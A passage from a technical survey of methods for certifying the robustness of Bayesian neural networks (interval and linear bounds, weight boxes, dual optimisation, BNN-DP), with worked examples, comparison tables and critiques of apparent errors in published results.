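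Intervals also lose track of how units depend on each other. If two hidden units both equal $x$ and the output is their difference, the true output is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives $-0.2$ to $0.2$. Linear bound propagation keeps this dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input and the weights. A product of a weight and a hidden value is not linear, but if $w \ge l$ and $z \ge z_L$, then $(w-l)(z-z_L) \ge 0$, which rearranges to

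$$wz \ge l z + w z_L - l z_L.$$

The right-hand side is linear in $w$ and $z$, and similar inequalities bound the product from above.

Wicker and colleagues tried both techniques on an aircraft collision-avoidance task, using a BNN with 512 hidden units. For one property, which required the network to advise a descent throughout a region of input space, intervals certified a probability of 0.974 in 136 seconds, and linear bounds certified 0.980 in 723 seconds. For other properties, which required the network never to recommend a certain manoeuvre in a region, both techniques certified 0.9999.

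They also certified networks for handwritten digits. For networks with two hidden layers of 512 units, or about 670,000 weights, the average certified probability was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. However, the perturbations in the two-layer tests were only 0.001 per pixel. If pixels range from 0 to 1, this is about a quarter of the step between neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image, so the region tested around each image contains no other 8-bit image.

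### How much probability fits into a box?

If the weights are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for each weight, so it shrinks quickly as the number of weights grows. The table gives the probability of a box that extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of every weight's mean, and the half-width a box would need to contain 98% of the probability.

| Independent weights | Probability within 2.5 standard deviations | Half-width needed for 98% |
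|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 2.3 standard deviations |
| 100 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.0004% | 4.3 |
| 1,000,000 | About $10^{-5427}$ | 5.6 |

The half-width grows slowly with the number of weights, so one box can contain nearly all the probability even for a million weights. But it is difficult to prove that such a box is safe. For example, the sum of 1,000 independent weights, each with a standard deviation of 0.032, has a standard deviation of 1. A box with a half-width of 4.3 standard deviations per weight includes the case where every weight is at its upper limit, which raises the sum by about 135. This combination practically never occurs, but the verifier must account for it because it is in the box.

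The method therefore works best when the weights vary little, as Adams and colleagues pointed out in 2023. Using many small boxes does not remove this limitation. With boxes of 2.5 standard deviations, covering half of the probability would take more than 130,000 boxes for 1,000 weights and about 36 billion for 2,000.

These figures are hard to reconcile with some published results. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* extends the box method and applies it to 40 aircraft networks of about 5,000 weights each. It certifies a safety probability above 0.98 for 74% of 1.8 million input regions, using five boxes per region with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. Under the paper's printed formula, five such boxes could contain at most 0.002% of the probability, even for a network with only 1,000 weights. The mismatch is far greater for the paper's image classifiers,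 with roughly 100,000 and 471,000 weights. These bounds are not valid for Gaussian weights unless the program used wider boxes or a different calculation.

The original algorithm may also have a gap. Wicker and colleagues merge overlapping safe boxes before adding their probabilities, but the printed algorithm does not check that the merged boxes are safe. If merging replaces two boxes with the smallest box that contains both, the new corners may include unsafe weights. The extended method avoids this problem by correcting the sum for overlaps instead of merging the boxes.

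Sampling the networks with HMC avoids the difficulty. The program treats the posterior as a finite list of networks, so each box shrinks to a single weight setting with a known probability. The certificate is valid for a system that uses exactly those networks, but not for the exact posterior they were sampled from.

### Extending boxes to the averaged decision

The extended method also bounds the class probability averaged over $q$. Within each box, the program finds the lowest probability that any network gives to the class anywhere in $T$, and it assumes a probability of zero for all weights outside the boxes. If one box contains 95% of the posterior and the class probability in it never falls below 0.7, the average is at least $0.95 \times 0.7 = 0.665$. With only 60% of the posterior in the box, the bound falls to 0.42, which is too low to settle a two-class decision.

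The same formula gives no finite bound for regression with Gaussian weights, because a regression output has no lowest possible value and some probability always lies outside a finite collection of boxes. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* also presents the formula for regression, but it works there only with a finite list of sampled networks or with weights confined to a bounded range.

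An upper bound on every class probability can also certify that a BNN stays uncertain. This is useful for inputs that belong to none of its classes, because it rules out perturbations that would make the network confident.

The paper's traffic-sign experiments used a network that distinguished two types of sign, with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel. After ordinary training, the convolutional network was 98% accurate, but the method certified none of the tested images. Training for robustness lowered the accuracy to 72%, and the method then certified 53.8% of 250 images as correctly classified. These certificates are among those that do not fit the printed formula.

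### Dual optimisation

One can bound the averaged output layer by layer instead of covering the weight space with boxes. Berrada and colleagues did this in 2021 with dual optimisation, which replaces one hard maximisation with several easier ones.

Let $z = g_w(x)$ be the hidden values for input $x$ and random weights $w$, and let $h(z)$ be the output. We want an upper bound on the average of $h(z)$ for every $x$ in $T$. For any function $\lambda$, we can subtract $\lambda(z)$ in one place and add it back in another, so

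$$\max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}_w[h(z)] \;\le\; \max_z\big[h(z)-\lambda(z)\big] + \max_{x\in T}\mathbb{E}_w\big[\lambda(g_w(x))\big].$$

Each maximum on the right involves only one layer. Any $\lambda$ for which both maxima are finite gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for the $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound.

For example, let $z = wx$ with $w$ and $T$ as in the one-weight example, let $h$ be ReLU, and choose $\lambda(z) = z$. If $w$ stays within three standard deviations of its mean, $z$ is always positive, so the first maximum is zero. The second maximum is 1.1, and so is the bound on the average output. If $w$ can take any value, $z$ can be arbitrarily negative, so the first maximum is infinite and this choice of $\lambda$ gives no bound.

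According to Adams and colleagues, the method of Berrada and colleagues requires weights with a bounded range, so it truncates each Gaussian at a chosen number of standard deviations. This discards a small part of each weight's distribution but a large part of the joint distribution. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 units, truncating at three standard deviations keeps only 0.1% of the posterior. The certificate would hold for a system that draws its weights from the truncated distribution, but it does not hold for the original BNN.

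Lechner and colleagues deliberately change the posterior of a BNN that controls a system. They look for safe sets of weights and then restrict the posterior to those weights, which produces a different BNN that is safe by design.

### Dynamic programming

In 2023, Adams and colleagues introduced BNN-DP, which bounds the averaged output without truncating the weights. It works backwards from the last layer. Let $V_k(z)$ be the average final output when hidden layer $k$ has the values $z$. If the weights of different layers are independent, then

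$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W_{k-1}}\Big[V_k\big(\phi(W_{k-1}z)\big)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinearity and $W_{k-1}$ contains the random weights and biases between the two layers. At the input, $V_0(x)$ is the averaged prediction. The program bounds each $V_k$ above and below with pieces of linear functions, which are much easier to average and to optimise over $T$ than the network itself.

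Averaging over the weights gives far tighter bounds than taking the worst case over them. Suppose a network has one hidden ReLU unit with a standard Gaussian input weight, no biases, and an output weight fixed at 1. Its average output at a positive input $x$ is $0.399\,x$, which stays between 0.36 and 0.44 over $T = [0.9, 1.1]$. If the input weight can instead take any value within three standard deviations of its mean, the output ranges from 0 to 3.3.

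With ReLU units, the main step has a closed form. At a given $z$, the value that enters the next unit is Gaussian with some mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and its average after ReLU is

$$m\,\Phi(m/s) + \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-m^2/(2s^2)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian cumulative distribution function. This average is convex in $m$ and $s$, so a tangent plane bounds it from below, and a plane through suitable points on the boundary of the relevant region bounds it from above.

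For classification, or with more than one hidden layer, the function to be averaged is no longer linear. Gaussian values have no upper or lower limit, and a single linear function is usually a poor bound over such a range. BNN-DP therefore divides the possible hidden values into a main box and the region outside it, bounds each part separately, and weights the results by their probabilities. Two regions per hidden layer were enough in almost all the experiments. The amount of computation in the basic method grows polynomially with the number of units and layers, but dividing the box further can make it grow exponentially with the number of units.

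As printed, this step's upper limit on a ReLU unit's contribution from the outer region is correct only if that region starts above the mean. For a value with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and a region that starts at 0, the limit is 5.4, but the true contribution is about 10. The formula for the main box should prevent this, but its maximum and minimum are swapped, so the box can end below the mean for some inputs. Switching them back would correct the error for a single unit, and the program may already do so. Regression with one hidden layer does not need this step.

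### How tight are the bounds on the average?

Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with the dual method on Kin8nm, the robot-arm dataset. The table gives the width of the certified range for the average output, where smaller is better. The dual method's ranges are for weights truncated at three standard deviations.

| Hidden layers and units per layer | Input perturbation | BNN-DP | Dual optimisation |
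|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 64 | 0.01 | 0.044 | 0.3 |
| 1 × 512 | 0.01 | 0.041 | 6.0 |
| 2 × 128 | 0.001 | 0.240 | 421 |
| 2 × 256 | 0.001 | 0.968 | 2,716 |
| 3 × 128 | 0.0005 | 0.964 | 232,812 |
| 3 × 256 | 0.0005 | 69.5 | 21.9 million |

BNN-DP gave much narrower ranges even though it covered the whole posterior. Its range hardly depended on the number of units with one hidden layer, but with three hidden layers, doubling the units from 128 to 256 made the range about 70 times wider, even though the perturbation was tiny. The two methods took similar time on regression, averaging 13 seconds for BNN-DP and 8 for the dual method on this dataset.

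The dual method may be able to give better results than these. For two of the three networks with three hidden layers, its range was wider when the weights were truncated at three standard deviations than at five. Truncating at three gives a smaller set of weights, for which the true range should be narrower here, so the optimiser had probably not found a good $\lambda$.

On images, Adams and colleagues measured the largest per-pixel perturbation under which each method could prove that the predicted class stays the same. For digits, BNN-DP averaged 0.015 with one hidden layer of 64 units and 0.0032 with three, while the dual method averaged 0.0102 and 0.0016. If pixels range from 0 to 1, BNN-DP's averages correspond to nearly four grey levels of an 8-bit image with one hidden layer and less than one grey level with three.

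For small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, BNN-DP certified perturbations of only 0.00007 to 0.00011, or about two to three hundredths of a grey level. The dual method certified perturbations up to twice as large, but only for the truncated weights. BNN-DP took 1.8 seconds on average, compared with 201 seconds or more for the dual method.

### Cost and scale

The times below come from different computers and tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the cost.

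| Method | What it bounds | Largest networks tested | Time per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, Cardelli and colleagues | Failure probability of one draw, with stated confidence | One hidden layer of 512 units, with perturbations of one image patch | About 120 seconds |
| Weight boxes, Wicker and colleagues | Safety probability of one draw | Two hidden layers of 512 units | 26 to 723 seconds on the aircraft task |
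| Weight boxes, *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* | Safety probability of one draw, and averaged decision | Convolutional network with 471,000 weights, subject to the doubts above | 0.5 seconds for aircraft, 25 for digits, 34 for traffic signs |
| Dual optimisation, as tested by Adams and colleagues | Averaged decision with truncated weights | Three hidden layers of 256 units, and small convolutional networks | About 8 seconds for regression, 200 to 550 for convolutional networks |
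| BNN-DP, Adams and colleagues | Averaged decision | Three hidden layers of 256 units, and small convolutional networks | 8 to 13 seconds for regression, 2 to 4 for convolutional networks |

BNN-DP is the best supported of these methods for averaged predictions, if the program uses the corrected formulas. For single draws, sampling is the easiest to trust because it does not require the weights of different layers to be independent, and its only approximation is a probability of error that the user sets.

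Research on certifying random networks has continued with *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) and *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025). The second paper concerns variational autoencoders, in which the hidden values are random instead of the weights. Its training method reduces the problem to one about ordinary networks. Earlier work did something similar for BNNs by sampling weights during training and propagating intervals through each sampled network.

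Sampling would benefit from faster verifiers, since the number of draws does not grow with the size of the network. Incremental verification looks particularly suitable because it reuses earlier work when a network changes slightly. Networks drawn from a narrow posterior differ only slightly, so much of the work for one draw might carry over to the next.
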